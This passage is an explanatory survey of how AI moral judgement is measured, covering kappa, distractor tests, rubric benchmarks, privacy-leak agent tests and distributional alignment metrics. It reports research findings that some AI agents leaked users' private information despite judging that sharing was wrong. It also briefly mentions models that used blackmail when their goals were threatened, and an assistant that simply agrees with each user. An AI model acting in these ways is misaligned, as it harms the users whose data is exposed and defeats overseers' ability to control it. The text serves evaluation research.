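The chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 0.22 for the best model and 0.51 for the human annotators. Every item has two possible verdicts, so guessing should succeed about half the time. The model's figure is probably lower because researchers pooled the labels from the five parts of ETHICS, which don't all use the same pair. Pooling makes the formula treat "trait exhibited" as a possible answer to a question about an excuse, which lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. With the annotators' chance agreement, the best model's kappa would be (0.889 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.77, about the same as theirs.

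The majority label was also easier for the models to match because it is less noisy than a single annotator's label. If annotators' answers to an item are independent, their rate of agreement implies that a fourth annotator would match the majority on 88 to 93 per cent of items, depending on how disagreement is spread across the items. The frontier models' agreement with the majority is at the bottom of that range.

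### Stated reasons may not be the causes

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). Norm datasets measure performance. Asking a model for its reasons seems to get closer to measuring competence, but the model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its verdict. Haas and co-authors call this the facsimile problem. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, researchers struggle to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

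Machidon and colleagues don't claim that the models' stated reasons caused their verdicts. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some evidence that models' choices can vary independently of the reasons they give. It sorted models' explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development and found that the stage didn't determine the action. The choice depended mostly on the dilemma rather than the model. Models almost always broke the rule in the trolley dilemma and almost always followed it in a dilemma about a doctor.

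### Adding details that shouldn't matter

Instead of relying on stated reasons, researchers can change a detail of the scenario and check whether the verdict changes, which it should not if the detail is irrelevant.

For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put the texts before items from three datasets, including 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, and tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. The first three are small models, and GPT-4.1 is now old.

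On the Norm Bank items, the texts changed the probability of a verdict by 6 to 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model, the verdict and the kind of text. Unpleasant texts had the clearest effect, raising Gemma's probability of answering "it's wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 points compared with neutral text.

Another of the datasets, MoralChoice, includes clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Here, putting unpleasant texts before the question lowered Llama's probability of choosing the moral action by 30 points. But no model's probability was more than about 9 points lower with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from having any unrelated text before the question.

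Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the small models, so larger current models may be even less affected. Shaw and colleagues had no human participants, so their study can't show whether models are less stable than people. They cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, but those experiments measured helping, not verdicts, and critics dispute them. Their results do show that a small model's score on Norm Bank items presented alone may not hold when the same items follow other text, as they usually would in a conversation.

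The way a scenario is presented can also affect a model's decision when the morally relevant facts stay the same. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found that models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to infer a person's demographic group than when the scenario stated it. This happened even when they inferred the group correctly, perhaps because an explicit label makes a scenario look like a fairness test.

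### Adding details that do matter to people

Other details should change a verdict, or at least they change people's verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 302 difficult dilemmas in MoralChoice. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family or friends. For each variation $v$ of a dilemma $x$, they measured the shift in the probability of breaking the rule:

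$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break rule} \mid v(x)) - P(\text{break rule} \mid x)$$

Nearly all of the 22 models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size.

| Change to the dilemma | People's average shift | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
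| Suffering described | 11 points | 4 to 18 |
| Family or friends involved | 12 points | 5 to 19 |

Sauter and Schirmer report that people responded most to family and friends, whereas most models responded most to benefits. However, the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the factors could be due to chance.

They also conclude that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas but respond differently from people when the dilemmas are changed. GPT-4o Mini leaned the same way as people on 65 per cent of the originals, and its shifts after a change correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, leaned the same way as people on only 35 per cent, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.18 to 0.61.

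The survey is too small to support this conclusion. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. A percentage based on 33 people has a standard error of about 8.5 points, and the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 12 points. The reported effect sizes imply that people's shifts varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of only 11 to 16 points. More than half of that variation could be noise, so even a perfect predictor of people's responses would have correlated modestly with the measured shifts. The design is good, but it needs several times as many participants.

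### Are models bad at moral reasoning, or are the tests at fault?

Results like these have led some researchers to doubt that models reason well about morality. MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and co-authors, seemed to support this doubt. It scores a model's written analysis of a dilemma against a rubric written by philosophers, which lists the points a good answer should cover. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

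Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the shortfall comes from the test. They make two main points:

1. The philosophers listed considerations, while the models wrote essays, which naturally leave some considerations out. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rubrics themselves, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. Their essays on the same 100 cases scored 68 to 72 per cent.
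2. Many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, although MoReBench's own instructions ask for points that most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

A rubric is a gold label for the reasons given for a verdict, so it has the same weaknesses as other gold labels. Zhu and Lazar show convincingly that a score of 70 per cent isn't evidence of poor reasoning. No person had written an essay for the same test, so nobody knows what a philosopher would score.

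Zhu and Lazar have a weaker case that the models reason well. Rubrics written by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, scored 90.2. They infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But the small gap may just mean that the test is too easy, since a long list of generic points would satisfy many general criteria. They acknowledge that a model could do well on this test and still be misled by irrelevant details, as Gemma 3 4B was in the distractor experiment.

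### What a model does after saying no

Whatever its reasons, a model that gives the right verdict may still not act on it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, tested this for privacy in four steps:

1. They collected 493 flows of information that violate a privacy norm, from US regulations, research on vulnerable groups and paid online participants. Each flow specifies all five parameters of contextual integrity, and at least two of three annotators had to call it privacy-sensitive.
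2. GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story, and then into a simulated record of an agent at work, reading calendars and emails. The record stops just before the agent sends its final message.
3. The researchers asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. The correct answer was always no.
4. They had the same model write the final message and checked whether it revealed any of the sensitive details.

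In one case, John asks an agent to help him email his manager. John's calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job, and the agent shouldn't mention this.

| Model (all from 2023 or 2024) | Correctly answered no | Leaked in the final message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

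Someone who chose a model by its answers would have picked Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaked nearly twice as often as Llama 3 8B. (Llama 3 8B was also somewhat less helpful, which makes leaks less likely.)

The gap between answers and conduct is partly due to the test's design. A model that answers no to everything gets a perfect score on the questions. A model answering a question is also shown the problem, whereas an agent has to notice it while doing something else. But failing to notice can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 still leaked in 24.5 per cent of cases when instructed to protect privacy, and some models wrote about privacy in their notes and then leaked anyway. Shao and colleagues built the cases to provoke leaks, so the rates don't measure how often agents leak in everyday use.

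### Newer agents still leak

Without an added privacy check, later models did no better on the same test. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports that GPT-4o leaked private information in 33.1 per cent of PrivacyLens cases and GPT-4.5 in 29.4 per cent. The check cut these rates to 8.3 and 9.6 per cent, so developers can greatly improve an agent's behaviour without replacing the model.

Newer models show the same problem in newer tests. On the 200 test items in *PrivacyAlign*, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 14.5 per cent of responses even when the prompt stressed privacy. Only 70.7 per cent of its responses leaked nothing and included everything the task required. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks and repeated the runs.

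| Software running the agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Leaked on first run | Leaked over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |

These benchmarks use different tasks, so the rates don't show whether models have improved since 2024. They do show that conduct depends on more than the model. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, and a single run missed many of the leaks. A score on a set of questions couldn't capture how conduct differs between OpenClaw and Claude Code, or from one run to the next.

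A low leak rate may again just mean that an agent shares very little. In *Loose Lips* (2026), pairs of models talked to each other on behalf of users. Llama 3.1 8B hardly leaked anything but shared only about a quarter of what its tasks needed. None of the seven models combined full answers with few leaks.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a closer comparison than the one in PrivacyLens. For each scenario, it compares what a model judges right as an observer with what it does as the agent in a matched version, where the researchers log a definite action. A logged action is stronger evidence about conduct than a model's answer about what it would do, which is what *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) collects with the question "Do you report?"

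The gap also appears outside privacy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Lynch and co-authors in which models with access to a fictional company's email sometimes used blackmail when their goals were threatened, although they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement.

People also fail to act on their verdicts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites studies suggesting that professional ethicists behave no more ethically than other people, and that people's opinions about eating meat are only weakly related to how much they eat. A gap between a model's answers and its conduct therefore doesn't prove that the answers were a pretence, though it does make them a poor basis for predicting what the model will do.

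### When the conduct is advice

Giving advice is a form of conduct for a chatbot that people consult about their lives. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' advice matches what people would recommend in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 situations, each with two possible actions. Ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and United Kingdom, judged each situation. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice and told them to commit to one action.

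In situations where at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, small models often did little better than chance, and even some frontier models recommended the opposite action 15 to 20 per cent of the time. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking because "life's too short". In another, 90 per cent of the annotators favoured a manager hiding their fear of layoffs from a worried team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

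Taubenfeld and colleagues describe such cases as departures from clear social norms. But they asked annotators which action was preferable "in your opinion", so the labels record personal normative beliefs, not what people expect of one another.

The study also compared models' advice with their own descriptions of it. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only situations on which people were divided, and in these people often favour the impulsive action too, so a rate slightly above 50 per cent doesn't clearly contradict a low self-rating. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

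### Which uses need more than matching verdicts

Matching verdicts are enough when the user needs only the verdict. A sociologist who uses a model to label 10,000 posts as rude or polite doesn't need it to share the annotators' reasons, provided the posts resemble the ones it was tested on. The same is true for a company that wants to predict roughly whether customers would find an advertisement offensive.

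A model's reasons matter when it has to explain a decision or handle unfamiliar cases. A moderator who removes a post should tell the writer why, and "disrespectful" is a poor explanation if the actual objection is that the post revealed a secret. Developers can check explanations by asking whether people accept the stated reasons. Changed-scenario tests are more useful for unfamiliar cases because they don't depend on the reasons the model gives.

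An agent that can send emails or spend money needs to be tested on what it does, over repeated runs and in the software that will run it. Its answers to norm questions can still help find the cause of a failure. If the agent leaks a secret but says that sharing it would be wrong, having the agent check each message before sending it may be enough. That check will probably fail if the agent sees nothing wrong with sharing the secret, because it relies on the agent's own judgement.

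## Should models be compared with the full spread of human answers?

If 55 of 100 annotators call an act acceptable and 45 call it unacceptable, a benchmark with majority labels records "acceptable", just as it would if all 100 had agreed. Some researchers prefer to keep every annotator's answer and test whether a model's answers split the same way. This test captures disagreement that accuracy against majority labels misses. Whether an assistant should match the annotators' split depends on what the assistant is for.

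Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions based on this proposal. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which teams could predict the distribution of annotators' labels for each item, each annotator's own label, or both. The items tested sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, but the method would work equally well for norms. The five ratings of reading a novel in church (1, 2, 2, 3 and 4) would become a target of 20, 40, 20, 20 and 0 per cent for ratings 1 to 5.

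### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The simplest measure is total variation distance. With $P(y)$ for the share of people who give answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ for the share of the model's answers that are $y$, it is

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the distribution of people's answers. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposed it for comparing models with divided annotators. If 55 per cent of people judge an action acceptable and 45 per cent judge it unacceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45 from the human distribution. A model that answers "acceptable" 45 per cent of the time and "unacceptable" 55 per cent is only 0.10 away. Yet a benchmark that scores each model's most common answer marks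 the first model correct and the second wrong.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Elangovan and colleagues used to compare the spread of people's and models' ratings, measures each distribution against the average of the two, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

Cross-entropy, which engineers often use in training, depends on how much probability the model gives to the answers people chose:

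$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 Q(y)$$

Here are all the measures for the item on which people split 55–45.

| Model's split | Against the majority label | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 45–55 | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 99–1 | Correct | 0.44 | 0.24 | 3.00 |
| 100–0 | Correct | 0.45 | 0.27 | Infinite |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, but that lowest value depends on how divided people are. A perfect prediction can score 0.99 on an item that divides people, while a poor prediction of 60–40 on an item where everyone agrees scores 0.74, which looks better. Cross-entropy is also infinite whenever a model never gives an answer that somebody chose. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that cross-entropy can produce paradoxical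 results, and the 2025 competition dropped it. For unordered labels, the organisers used Manhattan distance, which is total variation distance without the factor of one-half.

For ratings they used Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the scale into account. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. On a scale with $K$ points, if $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below point $k$,

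$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

One worker in five gave reading in church a rating of 3, and one in five gave it a 4, so a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 4 both have a total variation distance of 0.80 from the panel. The Wasserstein distance is 1.0 for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The second is larger because most of the panel chose ratings below 4.

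A small distance can hide a serious error. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a group that splits 70–20–10 over three answers and a model that predicts 70–30–0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They also imagine two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures is wrong about both groups, but its overall prediction of 50–50 is correct.

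It also helps to check separately whether a model matches the amount of disagreement among people. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) does this by comparing entropy, which is higher the more evenly answers are spread. On the example item, the 45–55 model has the same entropy as people, so it matches how much they disagree even though it picks the wrong majority.

### Few annotators make a blurred target

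The human distribution is an estimate. Five annotators can split 3–2 or 4–1, but not 55–45. The table shows, for a population that splits 55–45, how far three models would be on average from the split in a random panel.

| Annotators | Model that splits 55–45 | Model that splits 45–55 | Model that always gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
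| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Five annotators per item are enough to detect a model that never varies its answer, but their answers barely distinguish a perfect prediction from one that gets the majority wrong. Testing many items makes the averages steadier, but a perfect predictor would still score about 0.18 instead of 0 on items like this one.

*Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) drew random samples from the answers of 1,000 crowdworkers and found that 15 to 20 answers per item gave a good estimate of the whole distribution. Few norm datasets have that many. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have one annotation, so they have no spread to compare a model's answers with.

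Researchers can allow for disagreement among people by measuring how far apart two groups of them are. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), GPT-5's labels were 0.57 from the human labels by total variation. When the human labels were split in two, the halves were 0.45 apart, and a randomised baseline was 0.75 from the human labels. GPT-5 was therefore much closer to the human level than it would seem from the 0.57 alone.

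### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer options are labelled A and B, researchers can read off the probabilities of those two letters. They can also ask the model the question many times and count the answers, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option.

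Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these approaches in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, using survey questions and questions about how likely people were to read particular books. They asked models to represent groups such as Democrats or women. They had the model write out 30 answers in a row instead of repeating each question. GPT-4, now long superseded, scored very differently depending on the method.

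| How GPT-4 expressed the distribution | Total variation from the human answers |
|---|---|
| Estimated percentages | 0.229 |
| Thirty answers in a row | 0.278 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| *Equal shares for every option, for comparison* | *0.363* |

GPT-4 did worse than a program that gives every option an equal share when it was measured by token probabilities, but much better than that program when it estimated the percentages. A simpler test by Meister and colleagues suggests why. They told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were badly off even though the prompt contained the right answer, while stated percentages and sequences of 30 flips came much closer. A model can evidently have the right information about a distribution without producing answers in those proportions.

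A model's token probabilities can differ from the percentages it gives when asked to estimate people's answers. Token probabilities determine what the model writes next, whereas an estimate of 55 per cent is text about other people. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict how people in particular countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey. On 37 per cent of the questions, the option with the highest estimated percentage wasn't the option with the highest token probability. Liu and colleagues can blend the two distributions into one that usually keeps the model's actual top answer and stays fairly close to the distribution of people's answers. However, the blend is calculated afterwards and doesn't change what a user would read.

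A model that always spreads its estimated percentages almost evenly over the options will also look well aligned with a divided population, even if it has learned little about that population. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the estimates of OLMo 3.1 32B, Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's estimates typically were too.

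The best method also varies between models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched the spread of human answers more closely when they estimated the percentages themselves than when researchers sampled their answers. Models trained on records of human behaviour tended to match it more closely when sampled. Sampled answers are the right evidence for testing what users will be told, while estimated percentages are better for forecasting public opinion.

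### Moral dilemmas with about 32 judgements each

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, applied the idea to everyday morality. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept each commenter's verdict and reasons. Models may have learned the forum's habits in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral terms and discarded any retelling that it still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, each either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". (The commenters had judged the original posts, so some differences may come from details lost in the retelling.)

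Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then measured the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share. With two options, this gap is the total variation distance. The GPT models had the smallest average gap of any individual models, about 0.25. A council that drew its answers from all the models had a gap of 0.22. Models matched people well when at least 90 per cent of commenters agreed. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time in these dilemmas, usually "acceptable". All the models date from early 2025 or before.

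Two trivial programs provide a baseline for these figures. The dilemmas are divided almost equally among five bands of agreement, from 50–60 per cent to 90–100 per cent. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of about 0.05 in the band with the most agreement and 0.45 in the band with the least, for an average of 0.25. A program that split its answers evenly on every dilemma would have the opposite pattern and the same average. The GPT models' average was therefore no better than either program's. Any model with firm opinions would also show some decline on divided dilemmas.

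The gap also depended on temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut GPT-4o mini's gap from 0.34 to 0.25 without giving the model any new information about people.

People's and models' reasons differed more clearly than their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both groups' explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. These differences are probably too large to be explained by vocabulary alone, although thousands of commenters will naturally use a wider vocabulary than a handful of models.

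To widen the range, Russo and colleagues developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. Estimate how often people mention each value when they discuss a topic, such as family or work.
2. Draw a random set of values, with weights, from that topic's distribution.
3. Put the set into the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma in light of it.
4. Repeat with a new set for each answer.

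The average gap fell from 22 percentage points (the council's result) to 8, and in the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3 per cent. A version with the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, didn't help, so the detail in the 60 categories seems to matter.

The improvement is large, but Russo and colleagues estimated the value profiles from comments in the same dataset they used for testing. The 5-point gap is also smaller than chance alone should usually produce. A model with an even chance of giving either verdict, asked 32 times, would miss human splits between 40–60 and 60–40 by about 8 points on average. The test is worth repeating on dilemmas that were not used to build the profiles.

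### Who gets the kidney?

A model's confident answer to a question that divides people matters more when someone's treatment depends on it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices that earlier researchers had given to people. Two patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependants need the only available kidney. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

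Minority answers made up 17.3 per cent of people's responses. Across eight models, the share ranged from 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku), with GPT-4o at 3.0 per cent. Models and people nearly always agreed when one patient was better placed in every respect, but when the considerations conflicted, most models often chose differently from most people.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even after the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Without this option, a 50–50 split between two verdicts could come from people who are each certain but disagree, or from people who each find the choice too close to call, and the data wouldn't show which.

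Training on human decisions changed this only partly. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent without the coin option and from 45.2 to 65.8 per cent with it, about as accurate as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to choose the coin. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they chose it, the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of those misses were unavoidable, since one person's hesitation is hard to predict. Still, a model could match the overall rate of indecision while choosing the coin for different patients than people do.

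### Does training on one topic carry over to others?

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to opinion polls. Training with cross-entropy lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of training.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or technology, and tested it on the others. The model improved in almost every combination, most of all between related topics, for instance from politics to trust in institutions. Part of this improvement may have little to do with opinions, because training on any poll could teach a model to be less confident in general, which would bring it closer to people on every topic. Adjusting the temperature once for all questions, with no further training, lowered the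 distance to 0.17.

The side effects were harder to foresee. The poll-trained model got worse at general-knowledge questions. A second version, trained on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, got better at them but left about one in three stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. These results come from one tiny model, and neither dataset was about norms, so they mainly give developers a reason to check unrelated abilities after this kind of training.

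### Should an assistant imitate a population?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism, only one of which is imitating a population's split of opinion. The differences show in the imaginary town where 60 per cent of families keep their shoes on indoors and 40 per cent forbid it.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | When a visitor to the town asks about shoes |
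|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Give each answer as often as the population does | Answers "keep them on" 60 per cent of the time |
| Overton | Present the range of reasonable answers | Explains that families differ |
| Steerable | Adapt to a stated perspective | Says "take them off" if told that the hosts forbid shoes |

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tests them as separate tasks, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model for just one of them, presenting a range of views. The distributional answer is the least useful to the visitor because it is a confident instruction chosen at random, with no hint that the town is divided.

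Choosing verdicts at random to match the human split doesn't increase a model's agreement with individuals. On the 55–45 item, a model that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person 55 per cent of the time, while one that matches the split agrees 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5 per cent of the time.

A model can also match the distribution of human answers without offering more than one view in any conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a user sees one reply, not the distribution. Suppose an assistant agrees with whatever each user thinks. If 55 per cent of users approve of an act and 45 per cent disapprove, its verdicts will match that split exactly, although no user has heard the other side. Russo and colleagues acknowledge the problem of single replies and suggest combining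 several moral perspectives in one answer.

Even where imitation makes sense, someone has to choose which population to imitate. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that matching a population means repeating its harmful views in proportion to how common they are. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that opinions change over time and may reflect existing inequalities.

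Dickerson and colleagues reply to the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They ask what happens when one system answers the same kind of question repeatedly, as it would if many hospitals used it, which doesn't require treating the model as a population. If 60 per cent of doctors would favour the younger of two patients, doctors deciding separately would still sometimes choose the older one. A system that always follows the majority would choose the younger patient every time, turning a modest preference into a fixed rule.

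This is a good reason to measure the spread of a deployed system's answers, but a weaker reason to make those answers random. Patients in the same position have a claim to the same treatment, and a hospital that considers two patients equally deserving can hold an open lottery or refer the case to a committee. The system mainly needs to recognise that the case is contested and say so. Dickerson and colleagues also want it to show moral uncertainty where people feel it.

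Matching the spread of human answers is most clearly right when the model stands in for a population, such as when a researcher tries out a survey on it. An assistant can use the same knowledge to tell the user that people are about evenly divided, instead of randomising its answers. Researchers can score that estimate with any of the distances above and assess the assistant's advice separately.

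A model can match the full spread of people's opinions without matching the norm. In the invented office, the norm is to stay until the manager leaves. A model that reproduced employees' private opinions exactly would have a total variation distance of zero from them, and would approve of leaving at five 80 per cent of the time. When asked what most colleagues would say, only 10 per cent of employees answered "acceptable", so the same model would be 0.70 from those answers. The spread of answers about colleagues is worth keeping, because it shows how widely people share an expectation.

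## What other measures have been proposed?

Comparing a model with the full spread of human answers preserves disagreement between annotators, but each annotator still picks only one of the researchers' options. Several newer measures relax these limits or do without a gold label. Some fix faults in how researchers collect and compare human answers, but none guarantees that those answers describe what a group expects.

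### Marking every reasonable answer

An annotator who has to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" may find both answers reasonable. Whether reading in church is acceptable, for example, could depend on whether the book is a prayer book or a thriller. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose letting annotators give a response set, which contains every answer they consider reasonable.

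Suppose researchers ask two congregations about reading during the service.

| | Congregation A | Congregation B |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "acceptable" reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Find only "unacceptable" reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| *Forced choice: "acceptable"* | *60%* | *60%* |
| *Forced choice: "unacceptable"* | *40%* | *40%* |

The two congregations' forced choices are identical if the people in Congregation B who find both answers reasonable pick each half the time. But if a model answers "unacceptable", only 40 per cent of Congregation A finds its answer reasonable, compared with 80 per cent of Congregation B.

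Guerdan and colleagues write the forced choices as $O = F\theta$. Here $\theta$ lists the share of people with each response set, and $F$ gives the probability that someone with a particular set picks each answer. For Congregation B,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Many other values of $\theta$ give the same forced choices, so researchers can't infer the sets from the choices. To avoid this, they can add an option such as "it depends" and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, or they can collect response sets from people and the model and compare how often each answer appears in them. A model that matched Congregation A perfectly would be off by 0.4 on each answer in Congregation B.

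Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks to test how well eight old commercial models could stand in for human raters. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge by forced choices and Mistral Small was the second worst. By response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

However, the human response sets in this comparison were simulated. Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they tried different assumptions about how many people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The ranking changed when they assumed about 30 per cent or more. The models' rates ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 per cent for Mistral Small, which makes 30 per cent plausible for people but doesn't establish it. The experiment shows that the choice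 of best judge can depend on how people choose when they would accept both answers, but not that Mistral Small agreed better with real people.

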